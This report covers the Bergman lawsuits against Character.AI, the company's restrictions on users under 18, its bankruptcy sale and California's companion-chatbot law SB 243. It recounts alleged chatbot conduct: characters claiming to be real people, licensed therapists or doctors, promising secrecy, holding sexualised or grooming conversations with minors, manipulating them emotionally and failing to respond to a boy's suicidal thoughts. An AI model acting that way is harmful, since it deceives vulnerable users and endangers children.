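# Effects of Matthew Bergman's lawsuits on Character.AI's policies and on chatbot legislation

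## The lawsuits and what they asked for

Matthew Bergman is an American lawyer who represents families suing technology companies over harm to their children. Between October 2024 and September 2025, he and his firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, brought five lawsuits against Character.AI, a service on which people converse with artificial characters. In the autumn of 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat (unscripted conversation with a character) for users under 18. California adopted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems built to sustain a human-like social or emotional relationship with their users. US senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would bar AI companions for minors. It is hard to tell from the order of events alone how much of this the lawsuits caused. The answer depends first on what the families alleged, what they demanded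 and how far they got in court.

### The lawyers and the company

For 25 years, Matthew Bergman brought product liability cases, which hold manufacturers responsible for harm caused by defective products. His clients were veterans and retired construction workers with lung cancer and other illnesses from toxic exposure. In *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman*, Bergman (2026) told a Senate committee that he turned to technology cases after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified in 2021 about what the company knew about harm to young users. He founded the Social Media Victims Law Center that November. It now has more than 2,500 clients, according to Lewis & Clark Law School, where he teaches.

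The firm joined with the Tech Justice Law Project for the first Character.AI case. The group, directed by Meetali Jain, brings lawsuits meant to set precedents on technology. In the group's announcement, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, Bergman accused the developers of refusing "to provide even basic protections against misuse and abuse".

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November 2021. Both had been engineers at Google, where they developed the conversational model LaMDA. According to the plaintiff's allegations, as summarised by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to build their own product. In 2023 Google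 supplied the startup with cloud computing and specialised chips and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders. A Google spokesman told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), that the two companies are "completely separate" and that Google never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology.

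### Garcia's complaint

Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14. She alleges that he began using Character.AI in April 2023, talking mainly with characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, and became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. His parents sent him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia says the characters drew him into sexualised conversations, that he told one of them about his suicidal thoughts, and that the service had no adequate response.

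Character Technologies said in a court filing that Garcia had quoted the decisive conversation selectively and that the chatbot had explicitly discouraged her son from suicide, according to Insurance Journal. No court ruled on which account was accurate.

Much of the complaint concerns the app's design rather than what its characters said to this particular boy. Characters used human mannerisms such as stuttering, showed moving dots as if someone were typing, and often insisted when asked that they were real people. Some carried labels such as "therapist". The app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to report harmful exchanges or exclude indecent content. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) lists the safer designs that Garcia said the company could have chosen: a paid subscription as a barrier to children, warnings inside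 the app, reporting tools, parental controls, and a product without the human-like features. The complaint also lists restricting the app to adults as an alternative.

Garcia's legal claims were:

- strict product liability, which requires a defect but no proof of carelessness, for both defective design and failure to warn;
- negligence on the same two grounds, and a further negligence claim based on a Florida statute against the sexual exploitation of children;
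- wrongful death and related claims for the family's losses;
- deceptive and unfair trade practices, chiefly for presenting characters as real people or licensed therapists;
- unjust enrichment from subscription fees and her son's data;
- intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Besides money, Garcia asked the court to order warnings to parents and children that the product is unsuitable for minors, filters for harmful content, limits on collecting minors' data and using it to train models, and disclosure of where the company's training data came from. She also described safer designs, including parental controls and an adults-only service, to show that the maker could have avoided the danger. A later change of that kind therefore matches her argument that the product was defective more closely than it matches the orders she requested.

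### Why product liability

Section 230 is the 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. It bars courts from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have read this as granting broad immunity, and most suits against social media companies over injuries to children ended before the families could demand internal documents.

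To get around Section 230, Bergman relies on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. Parents had sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, and the court let them proceed because they were challenging Snap's own design, not anything a user had posted. Bergman likewise argues that a court need not treat the company as a publisher if the claim concerns addictive features or missing age checks.

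Bergman's larger aim is for lawsuits to put the same pressure on online platforms that strict liability put on manufacturers. In *Assaulting the Citadel of Section 230 Immunity*, Bergman (2023) compares Section 230 with the privity doctrine, a nineteenth-century rule that generally let injured people sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. Once American courts abandoned that rule and adopted strict liability, he writes, manufacturers had to count injuries among their costs of production, and they made safer goods. A suit like Garcia's is therefore partly meant to change the product, whether or not a judge orders a change.

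The theory does not always succeed. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms*, which Bergman cites, another federal appeals court rejected product liability claims because they were inseparable from Facebook's role as a publisher. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have an extra argument, because the company's own model writes the replies. Garcia pleaded that Character.AI was itself the provider of the content. Users write the names and descriptions of custom characters, but she alleges that the output depends mainly on the company's programming and training data.

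Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Miller and Lennett that he did not think Character.AI could "hide behind Section 230". He saw bigger obstacles in courts' historical practice of reserving the word "product" for physical things, and in judges' reluctance to blame a film or a game for self-harm. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who objects to strict liability for AI as a policy. He argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh its full consequences, and that it could discourage systems whose benefits are large but less visible than their harms.

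### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, relying mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and on the argument that Character.AI is a service, not a product. Bergman had designed his theory to get around Section 230, but Judge Anne Conway's order of 21 May 2025 does not discuss that law, so the ruling did not test whether he had succeeded.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims go forward. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact and the alleged conduct was directed at Garcia's son while she was not present. Garcia had already agreed to drop Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google stayed in the case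 on claims that it had supplied a component of a defective product and had knowingly assisted the startup's wrongdoing. The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and Conway allowed them to raise the point again after Garcia had gathered evidence on it. The ruling required the defendants to answer the complaint and let Garcia seek evidence to prove it, but it did not hold anyone liable.

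In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Conway held that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and some of Garcia's complaints were about words. Others were about design, such as the missing age checks and the programmed human mannerisms. The distinction would have been hard to apply at trial, because a lawyer could plausibly call a character's insistence that it is a real person either a design defect or an expression.

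The company argued that its users have a free speech right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as courts have let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But she said the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system that generates a chatbot's text) are speech. They had compared Character.AI with video games and social media, which do have protection, without showing how it was similar. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI tool. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

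Garcia's lawyers have since overstated what Conway decided. Tech Justice Law's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, says she found that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, but she only raised that doubt and left it open. Critics disliked her hesitation. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that defence lawyers would take "at this stage" as an invitation to change her mind later. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory, and the free speech group supported the company's request for permission to appeal at once.

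### The later suits and the settlement

Bergman's firm brought four more cases. Families sued in Texas before Conway's ruling (*A.F. v. Character Technologies*, 2024), and the firm brought the other three cases after it, announcing all three on the same day (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025).

- **9 December 2024, Texas:** two families alleged that chatbots sexually abused their children and encouraged self-harm and violence. One of the mothers later testified before the Senate.
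- **16 September 2025, Colorado:** the family of Juliana Peralta sued over her death by suicide in November 2023, at the age of 13.
- **16 September 2025, Colorado:** the parents of a girl identified as T.S. alleged that chatbots held obscene conversations with her, despite the strict parental controls on her phone.
- **16 September 2025, New York:** the mother of a girl called "Nina" alleged sexual role play and emotional manipulation, and accused Google of giving the app a fraudulent age rating in its store.

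The Texas families asked for more than Garcia had. They asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show they had fixed the alleged defects, according to *New Lawsuits Targeting Personalized AI Chatbots Highlight Need for AI Quality Assurance* in the National Law Review.

No judge ruled on that request. In January 2026 Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google agreed to settle all five cases. Bergman had represented the plaintiffs in all five and declined to comment, Duffy reported for CNN. The court documents did not disclose the terms, which judges still had to approve, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the suit. In late February an Orlando law firm was still fighting for a share of the pending settlement, according to the list of events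 in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

Because the settlement's terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it obliges Character.AI to keep or change any safety measure. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it contributed to a death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which does not bind other judges. Bergman's theory did reach a jury in a social media case in Los Angeles, where the verdict held Meta and Google responsible for harm from the design of their platforms (Opening Arguments, *Is Social Media the Asbestos of the Internet?*, 2026). That verdict came in 2026, too late to have influenced Character.AI's announcement on under-18s, the passage of SB 243 or the introduction of the GUARD Act.

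### Three questions about influence

No court ordered Character.AI to change anything, so evidence of the lawsuits' influence has to come from what the company and legislators did and the reasons they gave.

1. **Did it follow the suits?** Some safety measures came earlier. Google warned Character.AI in early 2024 that it might remove the app from its store over concerns about teenagers, and the startup strengthened its filters, according to a former employee's account that Insurance Journal relays. Garcia had not yet sued.

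2. **Did the people who made the decision credit the suits?** A legislator who names Garcia's case as a reason for a bill provides better evidence than a coincidence of dates. Silence from the company is harder to read, because a defendant facing trial has good reason not to say that a lawsuit forced its hand. Its later joint statement with Bergman's firm needs the same caution. Garcia also campaigned for SB 243 in person, so her influence as an advocate may be difficult to separate from that of her lawsuit.

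3. **What else was pressing?** State enforcement officials and federal agencies were already paying attention to chatbots and children by March 2025. That August a California couple sued OpenAI over their son's death, as the ABA Journal reported in *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, which put a much larger company under similar accusations weeks before California's legislature finished its work on SB 243.

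## Character.AI's changes for users under 18

Between October 2024 and October 2025, Character.AI announced four sets of safety changes that affected teenagers. The first three added warnings, filters and reports to parents but kept open-ended chat, which the fourth ended for anyone under 18.

| Announced | Change | Nearest event in court |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Disclaimers, crisis pop-ups and time notices | Garcia sued the same day |
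| 12 December 2024 | A separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier |
| 25 March 2025 | Parental Insights, a weekly report to parents | Judge Conway let Garcia's case proceed eight weeks later |
| 29 October 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | Bergman's firm had brought three more suits six weeks earlier |

### Warnings, filters and reports to parents

In the October 2024 update, the company added a reminder to every chat that the character was not a real person, and began notifying users who had spent an hour on the service. It said it had also adjusted its models to make minors less likely to see suggestive content. Shortly before Garcia sued, it had introduced a pop-up that directed users who typed certain phrases about self-harm to a suicide prevention line. It had probably been preparing the other changes before the lawsuit too, since it is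 unlikely to have built them in a day, but it may have known that a lawsuit was coming.

The disclaimer and the hourly notice relate to two of Garcia's complaints, that characters claimed to be human and that her son became addicted. Neither stopped a user from continuing to chat. The company still relied on whatever date of birth a child entered. Within weeks the news site Futurism reported that some characters would groom a user who claimed to be underage.

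Character.AI introduced its teen model in December. The company said it had spent the previous month developing separate versions for adults and teenagers, so most of the work would have come after Garcia's suit but before the Texas one. It designed the teen version to steer away from romantic and sensitive replies. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screened both teenagers' messages and the model's replies. Teenagers also lost the ability to edit a character's replies, which could let them get around the filters. Characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor" carried an extra warning against relying on them for professional advice.

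Outside testers criticized the service's safety for minors. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, judged it an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers in April 2025. That September, the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action reported 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, in 50 hours of conversations that adult researchers had held through accounts registered to children. The warnings on professional characters also had limits. Two consumer groups found a character posing as a therapist that promised "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

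Character.AI's March 2025 feature, Parental Insights, emailed parents a weekly summary of a teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they talked to most and the time they spent with each. It did not show parents the conversations or let them block a character. Because the teenager had to set it up by entering a parent's email address, it fell well short of the parental controls Garcia had proposed and did not help parents who did not know that their child used the app.

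### The ban on open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 the company set out a different approach. Fortune (2025) reported the timetable and the plans for what would replace chat:

1. Users under 18 could at first spend no more than two hours a day in open-ended chat.
2. The company would lower that limit over the following weeks.
3. Open-ended chat for under-18s would end by 25 November.
4. A new age assurance system, meaning a set of methods for establishing a user's age, would sort people into the right age group.

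The company checked users' ages with its own software, which estimated age from behaviour, and with tools from outside firms such as Persona. If a user's age was still in doubt, they might have to scan their face or show an identity document.

Teenagers could stay on the service and still make videos, stories and streams with characters. The main new format, Stories, is guided fiction in which the user picks characters and a premise, then makes choices as the plot unfolds.

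Character.AI said it made the changes because of news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats and how open-ended chat might affect them even if content filters worked perfectly. The concern about open-ended chat resembles Bergman's argument that the design can be dangerous whatever a character writes. But the company did not credit the lawsuits. It called the steps "more conservative than our peers" and "the right thing to do" (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits", which is a reasonable reading but not evidence from inside the company.

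Some of the people suing were wary of the announcement. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project warned that suddenly cutting off young users could harm those who had become emotionally dependent on a character. The falling daily limit partly addressed this by spreading the loss over almost four weeks. Garcia objected to the lack of detail on age checks. She called the company's solution "meaningless without transparency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

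### Whether minors still got through

On 8 January 2026, six weeks after the ban took effect, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, brought the first official challenge to it by suing Character Technologies and its two founders. In its *Complaint*, the Kentucky Attorney General's Office (2026) alleged that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate or using other known workarounds. Coleman also criticized Stories, which he said let minors set up scenes of explicit relationships and violence.

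In October 2026, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia made similar criticisms in a notice to the bankruptcy court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they argued that the restriction covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that people can circumvent it, and that it does not extend to Stories. They added that it "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", including by a new owner.

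These officials were all in dispute with the company, so their account is not neutral. A single test account is enough to check their claim about false birthdates, but it cannot show how many teenagers used the trick or how many of them the behavioural software later caught. According to the coalition, company records listed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025, before the ban, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. The attorneys general thought it likely that the company had misclassified a significant number of other minors as adults.

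The figures also suggest how many users the company lost to the ban. Karandeep Anand, then its chief executive, said that under-18s made up less than 10% of users, which roughly matches the share of accounts with a declared age under 18. If many teenagers had lied about their age, an effective ban would have removed a larger share of users than that, and a poorly enforced ban would have removed a smaller share.

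### Regulators and other pressures

On the day Character.AI announced its teen model, the Texas Attorney General's Office opened investigations into it and fourteen other companies over their treatment of minors' privacy and safety. In an August 2025 letter, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions told AI companies, including Character Technologies, that they would use "every facet of our authority" to protect children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

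On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children, how they made money from engagement and what they told parents. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Still, Character Technologies had to answer detailed questions about teenagers and chat only weeks before it announced the ban, and it cited questions of this kind as a reason.

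Disney also put commercial pressure on Character.AI. In a letter quoted in Coleman's complaint, it demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters and called some of the chatbots "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children". Character.AI had removed the characters by the start of October. California's governor signed SB 243 two weeks before Character.AI announced the ban, and senators introduced the GUARD Act the day before the announcement.

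The company was also short of money. In the summer of 2025, when its annualised revenue was about $30 million, it was already considering a sale or new funding, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. That gave it a reason to get rid of a legal risk attached to a tenth of its users, though it has not publicly confirmed that it reasoned this way.

Character.AI faced so many pressures in the same few months that dates alone cannot isolate the lawsuits' effect. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the attorneys general's notice of October 2026, several states began investigating after a 2024 wrongful death suit, whose details match Garcia's. Her case therefore helped bring in state regulators, and the company later gave regulators' questions as a reason for the ban. It did not say which regulators it meant, and the federal inquiry also covered six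 other companies. This is still better evidence of the lawsuits' influence than the six weeks between the September suits and the announcement.

Coleman's suit came too late to explain the ban, but it suggests that the families' approach had spread. It was the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Coleman used the standard language of product liability, calling Character.AI "a defective and unreasonably dangerous product", although he was enforcing Kentucky's consumer protection and privacy laws. He asked for money and for a court order to change the company's practices. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had urged more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, they wanted measures including safety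 testing, warnings and recall procedures, which are all familiar from the regulation of physical goods.

In January 2026, the month the families agreed to settle, Character.AI and Bergman's firm issued a joint statement. The statement is weak evidence about why the company had acted three months earlier, because both sides had an interest in its wording. The company wanted to present itself as a leader on safety, and the firm wanted to show that its clients' cases had achieved something.

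The company's dealings with the states continued after the settlement. The attorneys general said they had negotiated with the company over changes to its practices but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board also took action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

### Bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if nobody made a workable offer.

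Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court detailed figures. The table uses those figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which took them from the news site 404 Media. The monthly averages for 2026 are the reported eight-month totals divided by eight.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
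| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million ($56.1 million in total) |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million ($19.7 million in total) |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Overall loss, August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

Character.AI cut its computing costs by switching to cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of developing its own, but computing alone still cost more than the company ever earned in a month. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

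These figures do not list legal costs separately, but they can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. If revenue in August was still at its peak of $5.3 million, a loss of $8 million to $9 million implies total spending of $13 million to $14 million. Computing and salaries took about $9.5 million of that, leaving at most $4 million to $5 million a month for everything else, including lawyers, and less if revenue had fallen. The estimate excludes any one-off settlement payment. Lawsuits and investigations may have hastened the end or deterred investors who could have covered the losses, but they did not create the gap between computing costs and revenue.

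### The auction and the under-18 accounts

The sale made it uncertain again whether the ban would last. In their October notice, the attorneys general listed nine conditions for any buyer, including age checks that do not rely on a declared birthdate and continued limits on minors' open-ended chats. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the company's standard sale contract contained none of them. By then, the judge had indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules.

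In mid-November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before and offered $10 million in cash. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the signed contract contained statements by Character Technologies about age assurance and minors, but that these would lapse when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no safety commitments for the period afterwards. The ban was voluntary, and no publicly known court order or settlement term would oblige a new owner to keep it, although state chatbot laws might.

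By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. Its members asked the court to reject the proposed terms and, at the least, to keep children's conversations out of the sale, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). *Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale* (Cedar News, 2026) reported that the court had also ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review the sale.

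Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or any associated data. It also said that Smirks and Pangs was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

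The exclusion closely matches the minimum that the attorneys general had demanded a week earlier, so their objection is more likely to have caused it than the families' suits, which had settled in January. The exclusion has the same weakness as the ban, because the company can leave out only the accounts it knows belong to minors. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult, years of their conversations could still be transferred. Leaving out old accounts also doesn't settle whether the new owner must stop teenagers from opening new ones and chatting freely.

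The bankruptcy court still has to approve both deals. It has scheduled the hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

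## California's companion chatbot law, SB 243

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, introduced SB 243 with his colleague Josh Becker in January 2025, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Garcia had sued three months earlier, and an early California Globe report on the bill quoted Padilla citing her son's death and her lawsuit. Character.AI, by contrast, did not credit the lawsuits when it restricted teenagers' chats.

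### The bill's passage

SB 243 passed every vote by a wide margin. The table combines figures from LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Body | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| 30 April | Senate Health Committee | 8–0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
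| 3 June | Full Senate | 28–5 |
| 8 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–1 |
| 15 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–1 |
| 10 September | Full Assembly | 59–1 |
| 11 September | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 33–3 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Two Senate committees had approved it with no votes against before Judge Conway let Garcia's case proceed on 21 May, so that ruling cannot explain the bill's early support. Padilla was drawing on Garcia's allegations, which he could do whether or not she won in court.

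### Garcia's part

Garcia joined Padilla at a press conference in Sacramento on 8 July 2025, according to StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots*. She testified to the Assembly's privacy committee the same day. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that backed the bill, published her words in *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025). Garcia said her son had told a character that he was considering suicide, and that it neither referred him to a crisis line nor told him it was an AI. She believed he might still be alive if a law like SB 243 had been in force.

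The March version of the bill already required crisis referrals and AI notices, so those requirements did not come from her July testimony. But her October 2024 complaint, filed before the bill existed, had raised the problems they address.

Legislative staff write an analysis of each bill for the members who will vote on it. In the first analysis of SB 243, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), Padilla wrote that a Florida teenager's death had made the technology's danger to children evident. Staff illustrated the risk of serious harm with two cases, Garcia's and a Texas family's, quoting news reports about their lawsuits. Both families were Bergman's clients, and no court had tested their allegations. By July, staff had added other examples, including a man's death in Belgium and reports of ChatGPT encouraging users' delusions.

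The official documents do not support some press reports that Garcia helped write the bill. The final Senate analysis lists the bill's source as "Author", which means no outside person or group formally sponsored it. Garcia could still have given informal advice. In his statements, Padilla describes her testifying and campaigning but does not mention drafting.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The law firm Edelson represented them, not Bergman's firm.

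In a letter to every member of the legislature on 27 August, Padilla argued that Raine's death showed why the bill had to keep covering general-purpose models like ChatGPT (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025). He also praised Garcia as "a fierce advocate for chatbot safeguards".

Tech.co reports that the bill drew more public attention after Raine's death and news of internal Meta documents that reportedly depicted "romantic" chats with children. Any effect on the votes is hard to see. The Senate's majority grew from 28–5 in June to 33–3 in September, but legislators had weakened the bill in between, which may have won some of them over. The Raine case may have had more effect on the bill's scope, since industry groups wanted general-purpose chatbots excluded but the bill still covered them.

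Garcia's case remained more prominent than Raine's in the official argument for the bill. The last Assembly analysis, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), devotes most of a page to Garcia's son and one sentence to Raine.

### What the law requires

The statute, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. A product can meet this definition even if its maker does not market it as a companion. The law exempts:

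- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

Companies that offer companion chatbots in California have some duties to every user. They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. They may not let the chatbot engage with users without this protocol. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

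If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to an AI. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

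From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports will give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and describe the company's protocols, without any personal information about users.

Character.AI's changes of October 2024 already met some of SB 243's requirements, and its hourly notice was stricter than the law's reminder every three hours. Much of SB 243 therefore turned Character.AI's voluntary measures into legal duties. The law would have required more changes from a competitor with fewer safeguards.

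### Suing under SB 243

The law includes a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for the government to act. A court can order the company to comply and award the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

To sue under SB 243, a person must have suffered an "injury in fact". The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) explains that this means concrete harm, such as a mental health episode after the chatbot failed to give a crisis referral. A missing notice alone is not enough.

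Suppose a company knows that a user is 15. It omits three break reminders and twice fails to refer her to a crisis line, and she then has a mental health crisis. If a court counts five violations and finds that they caused her injury, the statutory amount is $5,000, at $1,000 per violation. She would receive the larger of that amount and her actual losses, which means $5,000 if her only loss were $3,000 in treatment costs and $20,000 if those costs were $20,000, but she would receive nothing if she had suffered no harm.

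The committee expected actual damages to exceed $1,000 in almost any successful case. But the statute does not specify how to count violations, and the total could be much higher for someone who chatted for hours every day.

SB 243 also leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, so a family can still bring a product liability claim like Garcia's. The family might cite a violation of SB 243 as further evidence that a company was careless.

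### How much of Garcia's complaint the law reaches

| Problem Garcia alleged | Treatment under SB 243 |
|---|---|
| No adequate response to suicidal thoughts | Covered by the protocol and crisis referrals |
| Characters that claimed to be human | Partly covered: the company must give a notice, but characters may still make the claim or use human mannerisms |
| Sexualised conversations | Partly covered for known minors: the law addresses explicit images and direct encouragement, but not all sexual role play in text |
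| Addictive design | Break reminders for known minors only |
| No warning that the app was unsuitable for children | Covered, though the warning need only mention "some minors" |
| No age checks | Not covered |
| Characters labelled as therapists | No specific rule |
| No parental controls or tools for reporting harm | Not covered |
| Use of minors' data to train models | Not covered |

The lack of age checks weakens the law's protections for children, because several apply only if the company knows the user is a minor. A child who enters a false birthdate may never receive a break reminder.

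In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, published by Senator Steve Padilla's office, Garcia said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. Her description goes further than the statute, which requires a protocol for preventing harmful content but does not guarantee that the protocol will work.

### Amendments and lost supporters

SB 243 was much stricter when the Assembly's committees considered it in July. That version required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Staff gave the example of unprompted messages such as "I miss you". The July version also required companies to tell all users that the chatbot was an AI, at the start of every conversation and every three hours, and to undergo regular independent audits.

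The Assembly removed the rule on rewards and the audits, and limited the notices. It also changed the annual reports. The original bill would have required companies to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up suicide unprompted. Companies now report only the number of referrals they make, so the public will not learn how often chatbots raise the subject. But the amendments also added the rules on sexual content for users known to be minors.

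Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill in July, but neither was on the final list of supporters in September. The pediatricians had praised the rule on unpredictable rewards, so its removal is a likely reason. The list is imperfect evidence of who still supported the bill, because the Transparency Coalition was missing too, yet its founders thanked Senator Steve Padilla in his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. However, when Newsom signed the bill, SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025) reported opposition from some child protection groups as well as from industry.

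### Objections from industry and civil liberties groups

TechNet, a technology trade group, led the industry opposition with the California Chamber of Commerce. They argued that the definition of a companion chatbot was too vague and asked whether a model that conducts mock job interviews would be meeting a "social need". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) replied that the term refers to the need for belonging, which people usually meet through friends, partners and family, so a mock interview would not normally qualify. It also responded to the argument that general-purpose models pose less risk, saying that people form intense attachments to those too and citing a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

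The trade groups also said audits and reports would be costly. Staff thought that large developers probably already tracked how often they sent users to crisis services, and that outside audits would keep companies from "grading their own homework". But the legislature dropped the audits.

Opponents of private lawsuits mainly objected that a company could face liability for a trivial glitch, such as a late reminder. They wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. The right to sue survived, but it requires an actual injury, which addresses much of that objection.

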